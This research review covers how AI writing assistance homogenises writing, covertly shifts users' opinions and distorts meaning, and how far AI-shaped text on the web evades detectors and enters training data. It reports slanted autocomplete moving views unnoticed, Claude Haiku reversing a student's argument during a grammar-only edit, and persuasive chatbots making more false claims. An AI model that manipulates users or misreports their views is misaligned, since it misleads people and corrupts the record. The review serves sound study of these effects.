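The 21 to 50 percent fall in variance that the researchers emphasise comes from a controlled test, not from the trend in published writing. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, with neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". Variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve main combinations of model, instruction and type of text. But it rose by 23 percent when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

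The rewritten texts mostly kept their content, with 87 percent of the scores for similarity of meaning above 0.95 (1 means identical). A text could still score this high with a softened claim or a changed stance, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that AI help significantly alters meaning.

Clues to the author's identity survived less well. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as personality, gender and political party from the original texts. The classifiers did worse on the rewritten versions, and were barely better than chance at predicting age. They also mistook more authors for older people, men or Democrats. But the classifiers had learned only from unedited text, so they may have missed new clues in the rewritten versions.

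Kosch and colleagues found that the vocabulary of CHI papers became about 19 percent more varied, which they say contradicts the claim that AI reduces linguistic diversity. But they measured variety within each paper, while Sourati and colleagues measured differences between texts. Both findings can be true if all authors start drawing on the same larger vocabulary. Consistent with this, Sourati and colleagues found that average complexity rose while its variance fell.

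A better test of the disagreement is how often different CHI papers share the same four-word phrases. The share of phrases that recurred in a second paper was 0.37 to 0.41 percent in the 2010s, rose to 0.42 to 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 percent in 2026. The rise was small and started before ChatGPT was released, so AI has had at most a small effect on how many phrases these papers share.

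### Writing with suggestions on the screen

Experiments on assisted writing find convergence more consistently than studies of published text do. Predictive text, an early form of this assistance, offers the next word or phrase as someone types. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025), citing experiments by Arnold and others, notes that suggested phrases can shape a writer's thinking even when she doesn't use them directly. Counting only accepted suggestions would therefore underestimate their influence.

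In Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment, whole ideas suggested by a language model made stories better but more alike. In the same year, Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less diverse when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions. Kosch and colleagues, who summarise both experiments, suggest that published papers may not show the same narrowing because authors use AI unevenly and edit its output.

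Writers may also converge on one group's habits. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 Indian and American participants wrote about topics chosen to bring out their cultural practices and values, some with AI suggestions as they typed and others without AI. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western patterns. They also saved the Americans more effort, so the Indian participants had to work more for a similar benefit.

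These experiments measured what people wrote with AI's help, so they don show how people would write later without it. GPT-5 also overuses far fewer words than its predecessors, so the older experiments may be a poor guide to its effect on vocabulary. They may still be a good guide to its effect on ideas or cultural references, because a model can narrow the range of these without repeating any particular word.

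### Why changed wording is weak evidence of changed belief

A chemist who picks up an adverb from a chatbot hasn't changed her mind about anything, and neither has a player who starts saying "mug" instead of "cup". Researchers chose words such as "delve" because ChatGPT overuses them. These words don't express a position on any issue, so their spread can't show which opinions changed, or in which direction.

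People also seem to adopt words more readily than positions. The players gave the chatbot's synonyms a weight of about 0.36, while participants in Costello and colleagues' persuasive dialogues about conspiracy theories gave the AI's position a weight of about 0.16. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the gap makes sense because a new synonym takes little effort to adopt and doesn't conflict with a person's other beliefs. It is also easy to give up, as speakers did with "delve" within about two years.

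Wording can matter more when it carries a view, such as when a chatbot calls the congestion charge a "tax on commuters" and the resident repeats the phrase. Anderson and colleagues worry that political and social beliefs could "seep in" through repeated exposure in the same way as vocabulary, and Yakura and colleagues raise a similar possibility for habits of thought, but neither team tested this. Researchers could test it with a version of the guessing game in which the chatbot says "tax on commuters" to some players and "clean-air charge" to others, then ask everyone a week later whether they support the policy.

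## Whether people take up the opinions of AI

Several teams have run experiments similar to the "tax on commuters" test, but with a writing assistant that argued for one side of a public question in place of the swapped phrase. They then asked people what they thought about the question, though most teams did so within minutes rather than a week later.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

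In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without AI suggestions. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made GPT-3 argue for social media with about half of these people and against it with the others.

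People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as those who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 (every sentence critical) to 1 (every sentence favourable), the texts of the two assisted groups were 0.58 apart. The full sentences suggested to them were about 1.7 apart, so people gave the assistant a weight of roughly a third in their writing.

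Laziness explains only part of this. People wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5 percent entirely from suggestions. Those who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group by 0.38 points, but those who took four to six minutes still differed by 0.20.

Afterwards, 45 percent of the people who wrote with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The two assistants moved attitudes by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, but they moved the posts by about 0.5. A developer who trained a model on the posts would therefore overestimate how far opinion had shifted.

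*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes later experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues on other issues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's view on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. For someone who starts in the middle of the scale, with the assistant at one end, that shift amounts to giving the assistant's view a weight of just under a quarter.

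Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. This had a weaker effect, so the suggestions must do more than supply information. The suggestions also affected the roughly 30 percent of people who accepted none. These people may have differed from the control group to begin with. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so those who accepted none probably started further from the assistant's view. The comparison may therefore understate the effect on them.

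The second experiment removed some of this uncertainty by measuring people's views weeks before they wrote. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a slanted assistant moved from their earlier position toward the assistant's, while people who wrote alone did not.

In all these experiments, researchers strongly biased the assistant toward one side. In the earliest experiment, 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary assistant is less biased, so it would shift people's opinions less even if they gave its suggestions the same weight.

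### Noticing the slant

Few people realised that the suggestions were one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues found that 10 percent of participants whose view the assistant supported thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those whose view it contradicted. In the later experiments, about three quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

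Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the bias before the writing task and others straight after it. Neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes, although the researchers had expected warnings to help.

Warning people about a chatbot's political bias can make it less persuasive when it argues openly. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which researchers told some of the 2,144 participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

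These warnings differed from Williams-Ceci and colleagues' in content as well as setting. A reader who learns that a chatbot favours the party she opposes knows which arguments to distrust and has a motive to resist them. She learns less from a general notice of bias, and she may not see a suggestion that completes her own sentence as an argument.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of open persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. In the final round, the unmodified models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

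Half a point is also about 12 percent of a scale from 1 to 5, so the silent suggestions moved people about as far as open argument did, although the issues, participants and questions differed.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. The researchers told the chatbot to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

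Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the strategy that worked best made the most persuasive models less accurate.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts and evidence | With other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. One model that was told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes 25 claims in a conversation runs out of well-supported ones. A user impressed by the quantity of evidence will still take in the errors with the rest.

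Hackenburg and colleagues expected that this ability to produce facts quickly could let AI outdo even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) confirms this by comparing AI with a group of people that included four world debating champions. Neither experiment can show how often people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot without being paid.

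### Changing sides and changing confidence

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone became slightly less sure or that a few people changed their minds completely. To distinguish the two, Wu and colleagues had participants rate claims from 0 to 100. They treated the side of 50 on which a rating fell as the person's stance and its distance from 50 as the strength of the belief. Someone who goes from 80 to 60 keeps her stance but loses two thirds of its strength, while someone who goes from 45 to 55 changes her stance with a shift half as large.

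They sorted every response by what happened to it.

| Change after reading the AI's answer | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Already agreed and became more certain | 28.7% |
| Still disagreed but became less certain | 9.0% |
| No change | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's view | 19.3% |

A count of changed stances would leave out the second and third rows, which together make up more than a third of the responses. The second row matters most for lock-in, since these people are now more confident in a belief they already held.

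People's beliefs moved 10.6 points toward the AI's position when its answer was hedged, 15.6 when it was plain, and 13.2 when it used phrases such as "undoubtedly". The emphatic answers moved beliefs more than the hedged ones but did not make people significantly more likely to change sides.

Participants changed weakly held beliefs more than strong ones, and beliefs about facts more than opinions (15.4 points against 10.9). The second comparison is not quite fair, because the AI was always right on factual questions and participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. This gave them a financial reason to listen to the AI that they didn't have on questions of opinion.

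The figures imply that people switched sides about half the time when the AI opposed their view. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people changed about a third of their judgements when an AI disagreed, but those judgements were about whether a set of faces looked happy or sad.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people who disagreed with the chatbot at the start moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about strong beliefs, because a person can disagree without being sure, and people who already agree have less room to move.

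### What remains after a month

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked some of their participants for their opinions again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The effect of the conspiracy dialogues did not appear to fade over two months, perhaps because the dialogues addressed each person's own reasons in detail. Neither Jakesch and colleagues nor Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured how long the shift caused by writing assistants lasts.

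Two measurements can't show whether the decline continues at the same rate. If 60 percent of what is left wore off every month, only 6 percent of the original effect would remain after three months. But forgetting often slows down, in which case most of those 4 points could last for years.

Repetition could make up for some of the loss. Suppose a person has one such conversation every month, and each moves her 10 points in the same direction. If 60 percent of the total shift wears off between conversations, it eventually levels off at about 16.7 points right after each conversation and 6.7 points just before the next. Real conversations would probably move her less each time, as she hears fewer new arguments.

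The timing of people's writing is important for the training loop. A post that someone writes on the evening after a conversation with an AI stays online after her opinion has drifted back, and a crawler still collects it.

### Letting an AI form the view

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe belief offloading, in which people rely on an outside source to form, keep or revise a belief. They set three conditions. The person must hold the belief partly because of what the AI told her, she must reason or act on it, and it must continue to guide her in other situations.

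Suppose the resident asks a chatbot to collect arguments for and against the congestion charge and then makes up her own mind. Guingrich and colleagues would call this delegation, because she has handed over the research but kept the decision. If she instead asks whether the charge is fair, accepts the answer, signs a petition, and a year later opposes a parking fee for the same reason, she has offloaded a belief, though she may feel throughout that the view is her own.

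The idea comes from philosophy and psychology, and Guingrich and colleagues report no experiment of their own. Some of their examples also use the word "belief" loosely. In one, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to an expensive supermarket and gradually comes to see herself as the kind of person who shops there, which could just as well be a habit.

Other research supports parts of the account. The experiments with slanted assistants meet the first condition, because the researchers assigned the slant at random and participants' views shifted toward it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memory for ideas and instead judged and developed the ones the assistant supplied. This could also explain why suggestions influence even people who accept none of them.

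An older experiment comes closer to the third condition. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted images in a simulated medical diagnosis with help from a biased AI. When they later did the task alone, they repeated its errors. However, people may give up a rule for sorting images more easily than a political opinion once someone corrects them. A full test would follow the same people from the first conversation to decisions they make months later without the AI.

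### Whether the new view gets into people's own writing

The training loop also depends on AI changing what people write. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested what text people are willing to present as their own. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political issues. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then produced another version of each paragraph from the writer's rating, notes or full text, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion.

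Writers changed the AI's version only 23 percent of the time, and usually only slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. Convenience can't easily explain this preference, since they had already written their own.

More than 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs on scales of 0 to 100. The same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident with AI's help than without it. The writers had said they would not want AI to make them look more extreme, but disclaimers about this effect didn't lead them to edit more or choose their own text more often.

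The AI-assisted paragraphs also influenced readers. In a further experiment with 7,996 people, they moved opinion 1.4 points more than the human-written ones. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had greatly changed the impression a writer made, and was not significant where it had changed little.

Developers could reduce the distortion, but users might like the resulting drafts less. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help. Generating several drafts and picking the one closest to the writer's predicted position cut the added extremity by more than half, but writers then preferred the AI's version only 49 percent of the time, down from 59 percent. A company that trains on such preference data would reward drafts that distort more.

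Röttger and colleagues did not test whether the writers adopted the stronger views they had approved. Jakesch and colleagues measured both text and attitudes, but their participants wrote with the assistant still on the screen. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues collected mock posts after conversations about conspiracy theories, which is closer to unaided writing, and the posts reflected the AI's influence. However, participants wrote them immediately after the conversations and at the researchers' request, so the posts do not show how many people would raise the subject themselves a month later.

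### How a small slant grows between people

An edited post also reaches the author's friends, who may edit their replies with the same AI. The slant grew this way in the Twitter simulation by Tsirtsis and colleagues. They measured the slant by scoring each post before and after a model edited it, using classifiers that compare a text with human-labelled posts and rate it from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

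On the Twitter posts, Google's gemma-3-12b-it moved the text toward the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism. Because those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, part of the slant may come from a general preference for positive language rather than a political leaning. The opinions models state when asked are a poor predictor of how they edit, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two. On atheism, the models stated favourable opinions but edited posts in the opposite direction.

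In the underlying mathematical model, each person's opinion follows this rule:

next opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read.

The number λ is stubbornness. When AI edits every post, readers see

opinion in the post = *m* × writer's opinion + (1 − *m*) × AI's resting point.

Suppose average opinion starts at 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, the AI's resting point is 70 and *m* is 0.9. The first edits raise the average post from 40 to 43, a bias of 3 points. If λ is 0.3, the average opinion rises to 42.1. People now write from that position, the AI adds its slant again, and opinion rises to 43.4 and eventually to 45.7. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is evenly balanced, the long-run shift equals the first bias multiplied by

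(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

| Stubbornness, λ | Long-run shift | Compared with the first bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.6 points | 2.9 times |
| 0.3 | 5.7 points | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 2.7 points | 0.9 times |

As with the simple formula for loop strength, the network amplifies the slant only if people give more weight to others' posts than to their own starting view. The persuasion experiments suggest much smaller weights for a single text or conversation. But λ describes the combined influence of everything a person reads from the people she follows over a long time, which a ten-minute experiment can't measure. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform and for human judges to check the classifiers.

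AI can also slant a post's message when it explains the post to readers, even if the author wrote it without AI. X offers an "Explain this post" button that uses Grok. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced this feature using X's published instructions and tested it on 78 posts about abortion from 2016, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of Grok's statements supported the author's side and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the author's side and 4 percent opposed it.

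The researchers then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Most of the difference came from one that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, they found no statistically significant bias in either direction. The sample was small and covered only one topic, but the result shows that a platform could easily change the slant of such explanations for all its users at once, without training a new model.

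## How much AI-shaped text enters training data unseen

The writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment usually accepted the AI's version of their opinion without changing it. If they had posted it online, a crawler would have collected it as human writing. How much text like this reaches the next model depends on how common it is on the web and how much of it developers can remove. Estimates of how common it is range from 10 to 35 percent, largely because researchers have counted different things.

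### Three estimates for the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that AI had written or edited text on 24 percent of the pages in the last snapshot. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

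They also ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. The AI share was 11.6 percent on the highest-ranked sites, such as the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and 27.5 percent on the lowest-ranked, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran a detector on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. The detector flagged 10 percent of the pages from July 2026, but 35 percent of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

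*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English web pages that the Internet Archive first saved between 2022 and 2025, with no more than one page per site. By mid-2025, about 35 percent of the new sites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text.

| Team | Pages counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% |
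| Visokay and colleagues | English only, same minimum length | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Pew Research Center | English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly archived, one per site | Mid-2025 | 35% |

### Why the estimates differ

Both 35 percent figures describe new pages, while the others cover everything a crawler finds, including pages from long before ChatGPT. Pew's two figures are consistent if about 29 percent of English pages date from after ChatGPT's release, since 35 percent of 29 percent is about 10 percent. However, only 10 to 15 percent of the sampled pages carried a date, and Pew warns that these aren't a random selection.

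The two 35 percent figures match partly by coincidence. Pew's figure covers nearly four years of pages, including many from 2023, when AI text was still fairly rare. The figure from Dolezal and colleagues covers only the newest pages in spring 2025. It also gives a dog-walking service as much weight as a national newspaper, which probably raises the share because AI text is most common on obscure sites.

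The gap between Pew's 10 percent and Visokay and colleagues' 32.8 percent for English pages is harder to explain. Both teams used Common Crawl snapshots from the same summer and relied mainly on the same detector, a free program called Open Pangram. One difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes and Pew did not. In its simplest form, the correction is

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

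The detector flagged about 1 percent of pages in Pew's samples from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all by mistake. It caught about 72.5 percent of fully AI-generated English texts in Visokay and colleagues' tests. Correcting for both rates raises Pew's 10 percent to (10 − 1)/(72.5 − 1), or 12.6 percent.

Visokay and colleagues also excluded the 42 percent of captured pages that had too little main text. If English pages were excluded at the same rate and none of the excluded pages contained AI text, their estimate would still amount to 19 percent of all English pages. The remaining difference may come from how the teams used the detector. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other clutter first, while Pew ran the detector on all the text in the page body, where a long menu could mask an AI-written paragraph. Visokay and colleagues also chose a cutoff that flags more pages of every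 kind, including 4.5 percent of their English-only pages from before 2022.

Their margin of error, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, is too narrow to cover all the uncertainty about the detector. They acknowledge that they can distinguish a rise in AI text after 2021 from a change in the detection rate only by assuming that the rate changed little. They also left out test texts that resembled the detector's training data. Including them would have raised the apparent detection rate on generated English text to 89.9 percent and lowered the estimate of AI text by about a fifth.

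The figure for pages without English, 17 percent, is even less certain. The detector caught only 36 percent of AI texts in other languages, so each percentage point of flagged pages above the false alarm rate adds about 2.7 points to the estimate. Other errors may make the overall figure too low. Visokay and colleagues ran a second detector on English pages, and the two tended to miss the same AI texts. When both miss a text, the statistical model counts their agreement as extra evidence that a human wrote it.

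Despite these differences, the teams agree that AI text is more common on .com pages than on .gov pages. In early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found it on about 9 percent of .com pages and under 1 percent of .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues put the shares at 29.5 and 5.8 percent. None of the three studies covers social media well, and a short forum comment would count only as part of a longer page.

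### How AI text has changed the content of the web

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about AI text. For each month, they compared the amount of AI text in their sample with a measure of its content.

| Measure | Correlation with the amount of AI text | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning between pages | +0.47 | Yes |
| Share of pages with a positive tone | +0.56 | Yes |
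| Share of factual claims that were wrong | −0.19 | No |
| Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | No |
| Repetitiveness, measured by file compression | −0.02 | No |
| Similarity of style between pages | +0.24 | No |

Comparisons between pages also give some support to both significant results. AI pages were 33 percent more similar to each other in meaning than human pages, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. But similarity was low in both groups, at 0.07 for AI pages and 0.05 for human pages on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, so the AI pages covered very different subjects. People may also use AI more for certain kinds of page, such as advertisements, which would be similar and positive in tone whoever wrote them.

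The monthly correlations are weak evidence of cause and effect. AI text became steadily more common over the three years of the study, so it would correlate with anything else that rose steadily in that time.

The other four results don't rule out an effect. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant. For style, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to +0.5. The measure was also crude, since it compared which three-character sequences appeared in each page. Sourati and colleagues, who found writing becoming more uniform, instead measured how much its complexity varied.

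The accuracy test was small too. Fifty people checked claims from five articles each, so the test covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. They checked specific claims such as dates and statistics, so an article could pass and still mislead readers. The results are still some evidence against a large rise in false claims, although about three quarters of the Americans surveyed believed they were seeing one.

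### From a spelling fix to a full rewrite

In hidden synthetic data, which passes for human writing, AI's help can range from a corrected spelling to a complete rewrite. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) use an edit ratio to measure how much the text changed. The ratio is the number of words that need to be added, deleted or replaced to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. One corrected word in a 200-word post gives a ratio of 0.005, and a ratio near 1 means almost none of the original wording is left.

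Researchers compared human texts with about 40,000 AI-generated ones and 273,420 AI-edited ones. The generated texts used a much wider range of words than the human texts and spread them more evenly. A simple classifier based on 14 such features usually told the two apart with over 90 percent accuracy. AI editing widened the range of words only slightly and made their spread less even, so the classifier was much worse at separating edited texts from human ones. A filter trained only on fully generated text may therefore miss much of the edited text.

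Detectors vary widely in how they treat light edits. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had language models polish 300 human texts to different degrees and ran 12 detectors on the results. After "extremely minor" polishing by Llama 2, an older model, ZeroGPT flagged 32 percent of the texts, Pangram 43 percent and GPTZero 65 percent. Several detectors also responded little to the amount of editing. One flagged 48 percent of texts after minor polishing and 52 percent after major.

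*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reported that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of lightly edited scientific abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. Such a flag is a false accusation against a student who only asked for grammar corrections, but it may be useful to a developer who wants to remove AI's influence from a training set.

Filters that catch AI-edited text usually also remove more human text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on application essays written before ChatGPT. The detectors rarely labelled these essays as AI, but Pangram and GPTZero both made more mistakes when the label "mixed", meant for partly AI-written text, was also counted. *MixDetect* (2026) takes a more precise approach and estimates how much AI changed each word. Its total score rises after further AI editing but hardly changes when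 one person edits another's text.

Some kinds of fully AI-written text are hard to detect. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector, caught only 32 percent of AI-written mathematical proofs. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the developers of Pangram 4.1 say that it isn't meant for AI translations. An AI-translated page may therefore count as human-written.

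### How AI editing changes what a text says

Light AI editing might not matter much if it left the author's views unchanged. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* tested whether it does, using 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar.

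The students made small changes in many different directions, while the AI models made larger ones that mostly moved the essays toward supporting self-driving cars. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronoun use by 31 to 56 percent, which made the essays less personal.

In one essay, a student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America might not be ready for them. Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready but added that this would change once people could introduce the cars efficiently. A later model trained on the edited essay would learn from an argument the student never made, labeled as human writing.

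The AI models received the experts' comments even when the task was only to fix grammar, so the comments could have encouraged some changes in content. But the shifts were generally larger without the comments, so the comments aren't the main cause. A greater limitation is that all the essays were about one subject, and AI models might write about it with unusual enthusiasm.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 people allowed to use a chatbot, 27 relied on it heavily, and their essays were 69 percent more likely to be neutral than those of people who wrote without AI. Those who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without access. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot, and people without a firm opinion may have been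 more likely to let it write for them.

### Abstracts, peer reviews, news and paid ratings

AI use in some kinds of writing may matter more than its share of the whole web suggests, because developers value some sources more than others. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that detectors flagged 9 to 15 percent of scientific abstracts from 2023 to 2025. No one confirmed which of these abstracts involved AI, but Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 at the same cutoff, so most of the recent flags probably reflect real AI use.

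Researchers can also estimate the share of AI-modified text from shifts in word frequencies across a whole collection of abstracts, as Visokay and colleagues explain. This works even when no single abstract looks suspicious, but a scientist who has picked up "delve" from her reading could add to the count without using AI.

Peer reviews, in which scientists assess each other's papers, contain even more AI text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* cites an analysis of 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. Pangram classified 21 percent as AI-generated and a further 39 percent as partly written or edited by AI. The researchers then compared the reviews of 9,000 papers that had each received one fully human and one fully AI-generated review. The AI-generated reviews gave higher scores on average (4.43, compared with 4.13) and were less likely to discuss a paper's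 clarity. These reviews are public, so a crawler can collect them as examples of expert judgement.

Newspapers seem to use less AI. Visokay and colleagues cite a study of 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in about 9 percent, mostly at small local outlets.

Paid annotation is harder to assess. Annotators, whom developers pay to write and rate answers, can ask a chatbot for help. The happiness experiment gives some idea of how tempting this is. Its participants came from a website for paid online studies, and almost half of those with access to a chatbot used it heavily. But they had permission, which annotators may not have. A developer could run a detector on a written answer, but a click on answer A instead of answer B contains no text to check.

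### What a filter would leave behind

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pages, and AI generated or edited 24 percent of them, the share Visokay and colleagues estimate. The removal rates and the even split between generated and edited pages are invented.

| Type of page | Before filtering | Share removed | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 760 | 1% | 752 |
| AI-generated | 120 | 90% | 12 |
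| AI-edited | 120 | 30% | 84 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 848 |

After filtering, 96 of the 848 remaining pages are AI-shaped, or about 11 percent. Seven-eighths of those are human texts that AI edited, so removing every generated page would lower the share only to 10 percent. Removing 80 percent of the edited pages, as Pangram might if they resembled the lightly edited abstracts, would lower it to under 5 percent. But if the stricter setting also removed 10 percent of the human pages, the developer would lose 76 of them instead of about 8, and the AI-shaped share would be 5 percent.

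Counting pages may also understate AI's share of training text, because long pages supply more text and are more likely to contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30 percent of pages with at least 300 words and 15 percent of those with fewer than 150. But page counts could overstate the share if AI wrote only part of the pages counted as AI-edited.

### Filters that developers already use

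Developers usually filter a crawl before training on it, removing duplicates, spam and text that looks poor, but this doesn't reliably remove machine text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) followed pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. Common Crawl captured 36 of these pages in two of its crawls, and one ended up in FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl. FineWeb's language filter rated the nonsense as English with 98.5 percent confidence.

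Its filters removed most obvious nonsense in the researchers' reconstruction, letting through about 3 percent of such pages. A fluent AI-written article is much harder to tell from good human writing. The researchers conclude that developers need to check whether a page is correct or where it came from.

Quality filters can also change whose writing enters the training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. These filters could reduce the amount of AI text if they favour established institutions, whose sites contain less of it. But they could also favour people who used AI to make their writing more formal over those who wrote without help.

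Developers may come to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training benefit even from data that filters would reject as poor. It predicts that eventually no existing filter will do better than training on unfiltered Common Crawl. The experiments concerned poor data in general, not AI text specifically, but a developer who stopped filtering would let in nearly all of the AI text too.

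Developers can also test a large batch of text instead of judging each page. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) measures the variety of words in a batch, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It then calculates how much the batch differs from text written before AI was common. Mistakes about single documents tend to cancel out, and the developer doesn't need to know which AI model wrote the text.

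The method still needs a clean sample for comparison. A simple cutoff produced four times as many false alarms as intended, though better calibration mostly fixed this. Myakala and colleagues also found that removing more text than AI wrote can harm a model. Their tests were small, and the vocabulary of lightly edited text may be too close to that of human writing for the method to detect.

### Provenance records and old archives

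Dolezal and colleagues doubt that detection will be enough in the long run. They also think watermarks, hidden signals that an AI adds to its output, are too easy to get around. They suggest cryptographic records of where text came from. For example, a word processor could attach a signed record showing that a person typed a paragraph and AI corrected two words. A developer could then keep text with AI spelling fixes and discard text that AI rewrote, even though the two are hard to tell apart with a detector.

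Such records would help only with new text from tools that create them. A person could also retype a chatbot's answer, and the result would look like human writing. Most existing pages have no record, so a developer who accepted only documented text would have to discard nearly the whole web, including almost everything people wrote before AI could have influenced them.

Archives from before 2022 avoid most of these problems. When Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from such crawls, it flagged only two. Developers need the copy saved at the time, because the owner of a page dated 2019 may have since rewritten it with AI. Language models produced some web text before 2022, but Visokay and colleagues consider the amount negligible.

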